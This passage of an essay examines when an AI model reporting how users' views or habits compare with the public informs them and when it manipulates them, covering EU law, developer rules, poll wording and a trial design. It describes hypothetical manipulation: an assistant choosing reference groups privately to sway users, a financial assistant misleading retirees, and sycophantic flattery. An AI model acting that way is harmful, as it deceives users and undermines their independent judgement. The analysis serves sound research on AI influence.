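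*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes three concerns about AI's influence on political views. AI could favour one side and shift the balance of political support undemocratically. It could change people's opinions in ways unrelated to the truth, which is a problem if democracy depends on an informed public. And it could undermine people's ability to form their own views, by deceiving them or bypassing their reason. Telling users what the majority thinks could raise all three concerns, because it helps whichever side is already ahead, whether or not that side is right, and may sway people who only want to fit in.

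They also ran an experiment with 4,088 Americans and six AI models. Most participants discussed a policy topic with a model, and the rest chatted with one about travel. About 44% of the policy group said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions shifted in directions similar to those in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens study balanced material and discuss it with each other and with experts. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was broadly desirable.

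Opinions didn't become more uniform. Their spread grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, not significantly more than among people who had talked about travel. However, the experiment didn't test what happens when a model reports majorities. The six models influenced people's opinions in much the same way, so switching to another company's assistant may not stop a user's opinions from moving in the same direction as everyone else's.

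Reports of disagreement could have the opposite effect. Peters argues that statements such as "Americans increasingly dislike and distrust the other party" convey a descriptive norm. If people tend to do what others in their group do, hearing such statements may make them more hostile, so the statements become partly self-fulfilling. In a study he cites, people who read an article describing voters as deeply divided showed more dislike of the other party. But Peters says that nobody had directly tested whether descriptive norms were responsible, and most of his evidence concerns behaviour such as recycling and saving energy.

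Newspapers have published polls for decades, and voters are entitled to know what other voters think. That is a strong reply to these worries when a user asks for a poll and the assistant gives the published result. But Peters was writing about journalists and researchers, so newspaper practice doesn't show that such comparisons are harmless. Newspapers also print the same figure for all their readers, and rivals can criticise the choice, whereas an assistant can give each user a different figure in private, just after they have revealed what they think. If it told supporters of compulsory voting what all adults think, but told opponents only what some group that disagreed with them thinks, no single user could notice.

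### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

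An accurate answer to "how many people agree with me?" falls far short of what the ban covers. Even if an assistant chose the 82% figure to unsettle someone, it would be difficult to show that changing their mind about compulsory voting had caused significant harm. A financial assistant could come much closer. Suppose a company designed one to tell retired people that "most investors like you have already moved their savings into this fund", and "investors like you" meant a handful of customers picked to make the sentence true. If people then lost their savings, the case might meet every condition of the ban.

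The Act therefore covers only extreme cases, and a comparison can be legal and still be unfair to the user.

### Four tests

One test is whether the assistant would have reported the figure if the poll had shown the opposite. An assistant that was only informing the user would have been just as ready to say that 82% of adults agreed with them. This test catches an assistant that mentions polls only to users whose views it is trying to change, as well as a sycophantic one that mentions them only when the results flatter the user. A company can run the test by giving the assistant the same conversation twice, with the poll result reversed the second time. However, an assistant that recited the majority view to everyone would pass, so this test alone can't rule out pressure.

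A comparison may be manipulative if the assistant couldn't state its purpose without spoiling the effect. "You asked whether this could win a referendum, so here is the national figure" is fine. Saying "I'm telling you this so that you'll feel out of step" would spoil the effect, which suggests that the influence depends on staying hidden. But people who nag are usually open about what they want, so stating the purpose honestly doesn't make repeated pressure acceptable. If the assistant adds praise, it should also make clear whose approval it is expressing.

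A true comparison can mislead if its reference group isn't one the user cares about. In the invented poll, the user planning a party meeting cares about the party, so giving the figure for all adults would make them look more isolated than they are within it. Sometimes users care about a group that can't answer their question. Someone who avoids genetically modified food for health reasons may want to know what other shoppers think, when scientists are the better guide. The assistant can then give figures for both groups and explain the difference, instead of quietly replacing one group with the other.

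One test is whether the user can check the comparison, which requires knowing who ran the poll, when, whom it covered and what it asked. With that information, a user who is told "82% of adults disagree with you" could discover that most of their own party agrees with them, or that the poll is ten years old. An invented percentile fails this test, and so does a real figure for "people like you" if the assistant won't say who those people are.

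## Should an assistant offer the comparison without being asked?

Users may not welcome a comparison they didn't ask for, even if it is accurate, relevant and easy to check. An assistant could avoid comparing users with other people entirely, do so only when asked, volunteer a comparison when a user's reasoning depends on a false belief about others, or offer comparisons routinely.

### Never compare

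The case for a ban is that comparisons usually do little good. The number of people who share a view is weak evidence about whether a policy is right, but it can still sway users who have no firm opinion. A company that bans comparisons doesn't have to choose reference groups or worry that its assistant is moving millions of people towards the majority. Outsiders could also easily check whether the company follows the ban, because any comparison would break it.

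But some questions are about other people. A user deciding whether to campaign for a referendum on compulsory voting needs to know how many people would support it. If the assistant won't tell them, they will rely on their own guess, which could easily be wrong. Treating every change of mind as harm is also dangerous. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged might lead the models to prevent changes that users themselves want.

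### Compare only when asked

When a user asks for the comparison, the assistant has less to guess. Someone who asks "Could this win a referendum?" is interested in voters and wants the figure now. The comparison is also less likely to sound like criticism if the user asked for it. And if the assistant waits to be asked, people who dislike being compared don't have to opt out. Few of the households that disliked their energy reports asked the utility to stop sending them.

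The drawback of waiting to be asked is that people rarely ask about things they think they already know. Someone who is sure that everybody has 12 drinks a week has no reason to check, so the most confidently mistaken users are the least likely to ask. Others may ask only when they expect to like the answer.

It isn't always clear whether a user is asking for the comparison. Someone who asks "Am I mad to think voting should be compulsory?" may want poll results or an opinion of the argument. The assistant can ask which one the user wants.

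### Correct a false belief about others

Suppose a user says, "Nearly everyone wants compulsory voting, so parliament should just introduce it." They have made public opinion part of their argument and got it wrong. An assistant that would correct a wrong date should correct this too, and the user can see why the assistant raised it. A correction can also encourage people. A supporter who thinks it's pointless to write to a politician because nobody agrees may be glad to hear that one in five adults does.

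The assistant has to distinguish a claim about other people from a figure of speech. It can check whether the user's conclusion would be weaker if the claim were false. For example, "Everyone drinks this much, so it can't be hurting me" depends on what other people drink, while the complaint in "Everyone at work drinks, and I'm exhausted" would stand even if some colleagues didn't drink.

The main objection is that the assistant decides which claims matter, and it could decide unfairly. It might correct supporters of compulsory voting when they exaggerate how many people agree with them, but overlook the same exaggeration by opponents. A company would have to check that its assistant treats both sides alike.

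Correcting a user's estimate of public opinion can also leave in place a worse mistake, which is judging a view by its popularity. A user who thinks compulsory voting is right because it's popular might change their mind after seeing a poll that shows it isn't. The assistant should add that popularity doesn't settle whether compulsory voting is right.

### Offer comparisons routinely

In experiments on sycophancy, flattering chatbots made people more certain of their opinions. Someone who discusses politics mostly with an assistant might go for weeks without hearing any disagreement. Regular reminders of what other people think would provide an outside view. If every user got these reminders on every subject, nobody would need to feel singled out, and the assistant would have less freedom to correct only the people it disagreed with.

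Telling people how many others share their view reassures more of them than it challenges. Suppose 20% of adults favour compulsory voting and 80% oppose it. If an assistant gave these figures to 1,000 typical adults, 200 would hear that most people disagree with them and 800 would hear that most people agree. The same happens on any question with two answers, because more people hold the majority view. If the assistant had already flattered an opponent of compulsory voting, the figures would add to the flattery.

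Some of the 800 may have expected even more agreement, so the figure could still make them a little less sure of themselves. An honest assessment of the user's argument is a better remedy for flattery, and it is useful whether or not most people agree with the user.

### Three users, four policies

| User | Never compare | Only when asked | Correct a false belief about others | Compare routinely |
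|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about bad sleep and mentions 12 drinks a week | Explains how alcohol affects sleep | Adds the comparison if the user asks "is that a lot?" | Adds it if the user argues that everyone drinks this much | Says that at least 85% of adults drank less |
| Argues for compulsory voting | Discusses the arguments | Gives the poll if the user asks how many people agree | Gives it if the user's case relies on most people agreeing | Says that one in five adults agrees |
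| Plans meals without genetically modified food for health reasons | Plans the meals, and may explain the evidence on safety | Says what scientists or the public think if the user asks | Corrects a claim that most scientists think the food is dangerous | Says what both scientists and the public think |

It is useful for the drinker to know that alcohol can disturb sleep, and the assistant can explain this without mentioning anyone else. A routine comparison would add a remark about the user's habits to an answer about sleep.

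The user who avoids genetically modified food is a harder case. Their mistake is about health rather than public opinion, so the assistant could correct it under any policy on comparisons. But a strict ban on comparisons would stop it from mentioning that most scientists reject the belief, which is some of the best evidence a non-expert can use. A sensible ban would therefore cover comparisons with the public but let the assistant cite agreement among experts as evidence.

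An assistant can cover most of the cases in which a comparison helps by answering requests for one and correcting false claims about other people. This is a better default than banning comparisons or giving them routinely. It will miss people who are wrong about others but don't voice the belief, which seems acceptable because such a belief often does no harm until someone relies on it.

### What the developers' rules imply

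OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has no rule specifically about comparing users with the population, so readers have to infer OpenAI's position from more general rules.

OpenAI forbids its assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as an example. An assistant that mentioned polls only to users on one side of an issue would probably break this rule. A complete ban on comparisons would also fit badly with OpenAI's view that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a form of agenda.

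On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI generally wants the assistant to give relevant context, including social norms, without taking a stance. A poll could count as such context. It also tells the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", without specifying whose acceptance counts. So a view's popularity could shape an answer even if the assistant never mentions a poll.

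One of OpenAI's examples includes an unasked comparison. A user remarks that the Earth is flat, and in the approved reply the assistant mentions that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. If the user insists, the assistant briefly restates the consensus and adds that it isn't there to persuade them. If the user says they know most people think it's round, but the horizon looks flat, the assistant turns to the evidence, such as the way a ship's hull disappears before its masts. This example supports telling the user who avoids genetically modified food what scientists think, but not volunteering a poll on compulsory voting, where there is no comparable body of experts.

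The closest example to the drinker's case is a user who asks whether it's bad to take fentanyl, a powerful opioid, twice a week. The approved reply explains the risks of overdose and addiction and suggests getting help, without mentioning how few people use the drug.

OpenAI's honesty rule offers some support for correcting false beliefs about what other people think. Under the rule, the assistant should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth. If someone's argument depends on most people agreeing with them, and the assistant knows of a sound poll that contradicts this, not mentioning the poll might break the rule. OpenAI also wants corrections to be gentle and never "annoying, persistent, or argumentative", which counts against raising the same poll repeatedly.

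A separate OpenAI rule bans content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may give him general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but not persuasion tailored to him. By inference, it also shouldn't search for a poll of fathers in their forties on the grounds that this group would sway him most, although most of OpenAI's examples for this rule concern people who want to influence somebody else.

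Many of these rules are defaults. A user can tell the assistant to stop comparing them with others, and companies that build products on OpenAI's models can replace the neutral stance with a one-sided stance. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know the company has done this. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT, outside customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

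OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow these rules, and the rules change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on August 18, 2026, that clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The claim that "everyone thinks this" is often such a premise, but the notes don't describe the new guidance.

Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models, so some specialised ones may behave differently. Anthropic worries about making people's views more uniform, which is a reason not to offer comparisons routinely. If Claude gave 1,000 supporters of compulsory voting the same discouraging figure, any effect would probably push most of them in the same direction. If it corrected only those who had misjudged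 public opinion, it would reach fewer people and have a better reason for each correction. This is also an inference, because Anthropic's stated concern is about Claude nudging people towards its own views, whereas a poll reports other people's.

### What users want

OpenAI has asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave. It compared their preferences among possible replies with rankings by GPT-5 Thinking, which applied the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

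The 80% is therefore least reassuring on the topics where comparing opinions is most sensitive. Compulsory voting is political, and correcting someone about genetically modified food comes close to criticising pseudoscience. Broad support for objectivity also doesn't show that people want an assistant to tell them, unprompted, that most people disagree with them. A survey would have to ask about that directly, ideally after showing people the comparison, because "useful context" sounds more attractive than "only one in five adults agrees with you".

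Users' ratings of an assistant may be a poor measure of how it influences them. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment with six AI models, participants rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most of the qualities in the questionnaire, which included accuracy and enjoyment. Yet it changed their opinions in much the same way as the others. A company that chose its policy on comparisons by user ratings could pick the one users liked most without learning how it affects their beliefs.

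### Borrowing a standard from deliberation

In that experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tested DeliberationBench, a benchmark based on the idea that an assistant should influence people much as a deliberative poll would. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls at Stanford in the 1980s. Participants rate a set of proposals from 0 to 10 before and after reading and discussing the briefing material.

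Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. New participants rated some of these proposals before and after a conversation with an AI model, averaging about ten minutes. The researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

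In an invented example, deliberation raises average support for a proposal from 3.0 to 3.8, and talking to an assistant raises it from 3.0 to 3.3, a smaller change in the same direction. In the real data, opinions on both national policy and rules for chatbots shifted after AI conversations much as they did in the polls, but the researchers found no such pattern among people who had chatted about travel.

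This standard is attractive because people can agree that a process is fair without agreeing on where opinion should go. Showing people majority figures could easily fail it. Suppose people who studied compulsory voting became more favourable to it, while people who only saw that 80% were opposed became less favourable. The comparison would have moved opinion in the opposite direction from learning more about the issue.

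Results that resemble those of deliberation can also mislead. In the original polls on national policy, the spread of opinions shrank by 0.13 points, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31. The AI conversations reduced neither, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. An assistant that kept reporting the majority's view might well reduce the spread, and so look more like a deliberative poll on that measure, but it would do so through conformity, without anyone having heard a new argument.

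Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want companies to train models to match deliberative polls as closely as possible. They treat a match of zero or below as a warning, but don't claim that a perfect match is ideal. A model might move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side, so they also recommend checking whether models lead people to believe true information and whether they represent different viewpoints fairly.

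Deliberative polls also have weaknesses. Someone has to choose the briefing material, and people in another random sample might have changed their minds differently. Hewitt and colleagues used only American data, and left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the most recent poll. They also accept that an assistant could sometimes inform people better than the poll did, so a difference between the two needs investigation before anyone counts it against the model.

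### Political opinions and privacy

Telling users where they stand politically requires the assistant to process their political opinions. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data that reveals political opinions as a special category, like data about health or religion. A company may not process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The most relevant is explicit consent, which requires the company to tell people what it will do with the data and get their clear agreement. The company also needs one of the law's ordinary legal grounds for using personal data.

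Inferred opinions can count too. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, so the publication fell under Article 9. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. So an assistant that wrongly infers that a user is conservative may still have processed a political opinion.

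When someone asks "how many people agree with me that voting should be compulsory?", they have already revealed an opinion, and the law still applies to it. But the assistant only has to find a poll on the same question. It doesn't need to infer anything else about the user or keep a separate record of their politics. The opinion may remain in the saved chat, where the user can at least see what they wrote.

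A stored profile is more intrusive. Suppose the company adds a note that this user supports compulsory voting more strongly than 79% of adults and probably votes for a left-wing party. The user never said either thing and may not know that the note exists. It could influence later conversations, reach advertisers or leak, and a mistake in it could last for years. A user who asks one question about a poll has not explicitly consented to all that. The GDPR also gives people the right to see their data, correct it and, in many cases, have it deleted. It requires a company that processes such data on a large scale to assess the risks beforehand.

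OpenAI's privacy rule in the Model Spec covers requests for private information about people but doesn't mention inferring the user's own politics. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless asked, which should make profiles of users' politics less likely.

Routine comparisons create the greatest privacy problem, because the assistant would have to keep working out what users think to find something to compare. Answering a question or correcting a false claim requires only what the user has just typed. If a user wants to know their place on a political scale, the assistant can show them the pollster's question and all the results, so they can find their own place without telling the assistant their opinion.

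## How should an honest comparison be worded and tested?

In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,801 people in Germany in September 2021. Second-order beliefs are beliefs about what other people believe. Half of the participants saw the results of earlier climate polls. Among the other half, 28% agreed that Germany should ban the sale of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030. The median guess of that share was 33%.

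An assistant could tell a supporter of the ban that "only 28% of people agree with you". An honest version takes more words:

> In September 2021, YouGov surveyed about 1,400 people in Germany, and 28% agreed that the country should ban the sale of all new petrol and diesel cars by 2030. The true share could easily have been five points higher or lower, and opinion may have changed since. The survey measured how popular the ban was, not whether it's a good idea.

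### Before the figure

The assistant should usually ask for the user's guess first, because people seem to learn more from a figure that contradicts their guess. *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* reports two studies, with 704 and 1,073 people, in which some participants predicted a piece of evidence before seeing it and others only saw it. Among both Democrats and Republicans, those whose predictions were badly wrong changed their beliefs more than those who made no prediction.

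Asking for a guess can also backfire. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, 483 Democrats and Republicans guessed how much the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices, and most then saw real survey answers. Those whose guesses were further off trusted the data less. An assistant that asks for a guess should therefore have the source ready.

It may help to ask about the whole range of opinion. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, asked 788 Canadian local politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale and to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. Most overestimated how conservative their constituents were, but the drawings were about half as biased as the single placements. An assistant could similarly ask, "Out of 100 adults, how many do you think would say yes, how many no, and how many would have no opinion?"

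Asking users to guess the figure first may annoy someone who asked a simple question. If the user would rather not guess, or has already revealed their guess by saying that "everyone drinks this much", the assistant should just give the figure.

The user should also choose the reference group before seeing any results. Otherwise the user or the assistant could keep trying groups until one flattered the user.

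### The question and the margin

The assistant should quote the poll's exact question, because similar questions can get different answers. In a 2019 poll that Barnfield and colleagues used, 73% of Germans thought taxing aviation fuel was a "rather good" idea, but in their own survey, 59.8% agreed that the government should impose such a tax. In another poll, 90% of Germans thought that human activity contributes strongly to global warming, but only 64.6% in the researchers' own survey agreed that it is the primary cause.

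Accurate figures can mislead people about questions the figures don't cover. Two weeks after seeing the earlier polls, which didn't mention a car ban, participants estimated that support for the ban was about two percentage points higher than people who hadn't seen the polls did. The typical guess was already too high, so beliefs about the ban became slightly less accurate on average.

The assistant should also say how far off the poll might be. Pollsters usually give only the margin for random sampling, which Kennedy (2024) calls "usually too small" in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*. She reports that 55% of American election polls in 2020 missed by more than their stated margin. That figure overstates the problem because it compares errors in the gap between two candidates with a margin meant for one candidate's share. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* used a margin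 suited to the gap and found that about 23% of 10,443 election polls missed by more than that margin, when only 5% should have. Both sources discuss doubling the stated margin as a more realistic guide.

Polls on compulsory voting can't be checked against an election result, so doubling the margin of error is only a rule of thumb for them. The main difficulty is people who don't answer. If one person in ten responds to a poll and 20% of respondents say yes, true support could be anywhere from 2% to 92%, because we know nothing about the other 90% of people. Pollsters narrow this range by assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a measure that includes error from nonresponse as well as sampling error.

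Warnings about uncertainty can make people dismiss a figure. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* cites an experiment by Druckman in which a correction about political opponents lost its effect when a caveat about the uncertainty of polls followed it. The data journalists interviewed for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) thought ranges give a more realistic picture, but several feared readers would take them as a sign of unreliable information. When the German magazine *Der Spiegel* showed the uncertainty in an election poll, two-thirds of the 98 readers who answered a survey found the graphic useful, according to *Uncertainty Visualization in Data Journalism*. But those readers volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested.

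Research on trust is mixed, but giving a numerical range seems to damage trust less than telling people that experts disagree. "This could be five points too high or too low" is also more useful than "polls can be wrong", because the user can see whether the error would change the answer.

### The spread and its meaning

The assistant should show the full distribution of answers. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* tested three charts. One showed only the average answer, another added a bar covering the middle 75% of answers, and the last added a dot for every respondent. When asked later, people who saw the dots recalled the average about as well as people who saw only the average. Those who saw the bar did one to three points worse on a 100-point scale.

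The bar may have confused people because it looked like a margin of error. An assistant can avoid this by giving the answers as counts, such as "out of 100 adults, 20 were in favour, 45 were against and 35 had no opinion", and stating the margin of error separately.

The assistant should then say what the figure doesn't show, above all that a common view or habit isn't necessarily correct or healthy. One sentence is enough, but it should fit the subject, because people would soon skip a general disclaimer that followed every statistic.

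Where experts largely agree, the assistant should report that separately from public opinion. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* re-analysed data from about 6,300 Americans and 7,000 people in 27 countries, and found that telling people about a 97% scientific consensus corrected their misperceptions. The correction remained even when the analysis treated everyone who answered near 97% as if they were only repeating the number or trying to please the researchers, so those motives can't fully explain it. If the assistant said only that "most people and most scientists agree", the user couldn't distinguish the evidence from the view's popularity.

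### Should the assistant add approval?

The best-known remedy for the boomerang effect is to add a sign of approval, like the smiling faces in San Marcos, though the evidence that this works is borderline. Someone also has to decide what deserves approval.

Suppose a user who asked for help getting below five drinks a week has cut down to two and asks how that compares. According to Gallup, the average American drinker had 3.2 drinks in the past week, so the user might conclude that they can have another. The assistant can say, "You've met your goal of getting below five, and the average isn't a target." This approves of the user's progress only against the goal they chose.

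When an assistant compares a user's view on compulsory voting with the population's, it should leave out any approval, because approval takes a side. Telling a supporter "It's good that you think for yourself" encourages them to stay in the minority, and telling an opponent "you're in good company" rewards them for being in the majority.

Friendly wording can also make people less critical. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) showed 61 community health workers in rural India the same health advice in four styles. The workers liked advice told through other workers' stories best, but often trusted it even when it was wrong. They liked the health department's formal voice least, but it made them more likely to question bad advice.

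### Replies to the three users

The drinker has asked about sleep, mentioned 12 drinks a week, and now asks, "Is that a lot?" This would be a poor reply:

> Yes, you drink more than 85% of adults. It might be time to think about your relationship with alcohol.

The figure is accurate, but the reply doesn't say where it comes from or that it counts people who never drink. The second sentence treats an unusual amount as a personal problem. A better reply would come after the assistant had asked for a guess and a reference group, and the user had chosen American women:

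> It's more than most women have. In a 2020 US survey, about 90% of women said they had seven drinks or fewer in a typical week, and 38% hadn't drunk at all that year. Among women who drink, about 84% had seven or fewer. People often under-report their drinking, so the real gap may be smaller. These figures don't show what's safe for you, which also depends on how many you have at once. Alcohol can disturb sleep, so you could try a week with less and see whether you sleep better.

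The figures come from the Alcohol Research Group. Of every 100 women, 38 didn't drink and 52 had seven or fewer drinks a week, so those 52 make up 84% of the 62 who drank. The equivalent for men is about 69%. According to PHI's *Translating Drinking Trends into Easy-to-Use Tools for Health Practitioners and Patients*, the group's chart records people's average weekly drinking over the previous 12 months. For a user who describes a usual week, that is a better match than Gallup's question about the past seven days. The reply contains no praise or blame because the user asked for information.

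The supporter of compulsory voting says, "Nearly everyone wants this, so parliament should get on with it." A poor reply would be:

> Actually, only 20% of people agree with you. You're in a small minority.

"Actually" and "only" make the user sound foolish, and "small minority" hides the people with no opinion. A better reply, using an invented poll, would be:

> I don't think it's nearly everyone. A national poll of 1,000 adults in March 2026 asked, "Should voting be compulsory, with a fine for people who don't vote?" 20% said yes, 45% said no and 35% had no opinion. The figures could be off by about five points. The result matters if you're relying on public support, but it doesn't settle whether the policy is right. Would you like to look at how supporters might win over the undecided, or go back to the arguments?

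The assistant doesn't need to ask for a guess, because the user has just given one. The assistant explains why the poll is relevant and offers to keep helping with the user's own case. It could have used almost the same wording if 80% had said yes, so it passes one of the tests for manipulation.

The third user asks for a week of meals without genetically modified ingredients because "everyone knows they're bad for you". A poor reply would be:

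> Lots of people feel the same way, and it's great that you're being careful! Here's your plan.

This flatters the user and treats popularity as a reason to believe the claim. A better reply would give the meal plan and then add:

> Most scientists who study these foods think the approved ones are as safe to eat as other food. Reviews comparing countries that eat a lot of them with countries that eat few haven't found that they cause harm. Many people worry about them, but their worry isn't evidence about safety. You may have other reasons for avoiding them, so I've kept them out of the whole plan.

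The assistant does what the user asked and still corrects the mistake. It distinguishes what scientists think from what the public thinks, and should link to the reviews it relies on.

### When the right answer is no comparison

Suppose an American who votes for neither party asks whether other independents support compulsory voting. The Marquette Law School Poll's *Methodology Statement* (2026) describes a national survey of 1,076 adults that July, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Only 172 were independents, and the margin for that group was 7.9 points.

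If that survey had asked about compulsory voting and 45% of the independents had been in favour, doubling the margin would give a range from about 29% to 61%. The assistant couldn't say whether most independents agree with the user. It should reply:

> I can't answer that reliably. The best recent poll I found included only 172 independents, too few to tell whether most of them agree with you. I can look for a larger survey, or tell you what adults in general said.

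The reply leaves out the 45% because the user might remember the number and forget the warning, but the user can still ask for the number. A workable rule is to give a comparison only if its main message would be true at both ends of the range. A figure of 20% for all adults passes because the whole range, about 14% to 26%, is well below half.

The assistant should also leave out polls that anyone can join, such as votes on a website. *Covering Polls*, a handbook for journalists, lists 20 questions to ask about a poll and advises against reporting unscientific polls at all.

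### A trial that could settle it

Most of the evidence for this wording comes from surveys, charts and fixed messages. A company could test the wording in real conversations, with one trial on a contested policy and another among people who want to drink less. A week before the conversation, participants would report their own views or habits and guess other people's on a dozen subjects, so that none stood out. Each participant would then talk to an assistant that behaved in one of four ways.

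| Group | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| No comparison | Discusses the subject without saying what other people think or do |
| Figure alone | Also gives one figure, such as "20% of adults support this" |
| Figure with guess and source | Asks for a guess, then gives the full honest message |
| Figure with approval | Gives the figure and praises the user's progress or opinion |

The policy trial would include the approval group to measure the harm, and the researchers should tell participants afterwards that the praise was part of the experiment. If the full message did best, the researchers would need another trial to find out whether the guess or the source was responsible.

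The first outcome to test is how accurately people estimate others' views. Straight after the chat, people could score well by repeating the number they had just seen. In *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart recommend asking again some weeks later, using different scales, and presenting the later survey as an unrelated study so that people don't try to please the researchers.

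A month's wait matters because people forget. In one study that Haaland and colleagues list, people who learned a government debt figure at first moved their estimates 62% of the way from their original guess to the truth, but four weeks later their estimates were only 21% of the way there. At those rates, someone who guessed that 60% of adults support compulsory voting and learned that 20% do would say 35% at first and 52% a month later.

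The researchers would also measure whether people's views or habits changed and whether they felt pressured. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) studied reactance (resistance to perceived pressure) when a chatbot commented on people's choices about diet, sleep and money, and its approach could be adapted. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from several AI models at once, and in some tasks those who reported more social pressure relied more on the majority's advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) has ready-made questions about whether a chatbot seemed balanced, repeated itself and put the user's decision first.

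The last outcome is willingness to speak up. Barnfield and colleagues cite a study in which American students were more willing to discuss climate change when they believed their peers shared their views. A supporter of compulsory voting who learns that few people agree might become less willing to discuss it. The researchers could offer participants a real petition to sign or a discussion with a stranger, since an action is better evidence of willingness than a stated intention.

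### How many people, and what would count as failure

Suppose the trial should be able to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. With n people in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations. A result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that 80% of the time (80% power), the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. So:

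n = 2 × (2.80 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 people per group

For an effect of 0.15, the same formula gives about 700 people per group, the minimum that Haaland and colleagues recommend. They suggest allowing for 30% of participants to drop out before the follow-up, and Barnfield and colleagues lost 28% in about two weeks. The trial would therefore need to start with about 2,240 people per group, or nearly 9,000 for each subject. To guard against chance findings when comparing three groups with the control, it would need about 2,090 per group at the end.

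They should publish in advance which results would count against the feature:

| Outcome | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy about others | After a month, people are no more accurate than those who got no comparison |
| Own view on the policy | People who had already guessed correctly still move towards the majority |
| Drinking | People who wanted to cut down drink more than those who got no comparison |
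| Felt pressure | People feel more pressed than those who got no comparison |
| Speaking up | People in the minority become less willing to give their opinion |

People who had already guessed the figure correctly would learn little from it, so if they still moved towards the majority, pressure would be a more likely explanation than information. The feature is meant to inform people, so it wouldn't count against it if nobody's opinion of compulsory voting changed. The researchers should also analyze people who were told that most others agreed with them separately from people who were told that most disagreed, so that changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

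With 1,570 people per group, a trial that found no difference in felt pressure could rule out an increase of more than about 0.07 standard deviations. But it would be too small to reliably detect the hypothetical fall in support from 18% to 17.1%, in which one in 20 supporters changed sides. That would take about 28,000 people per group, which a company with a billion users could recruit.
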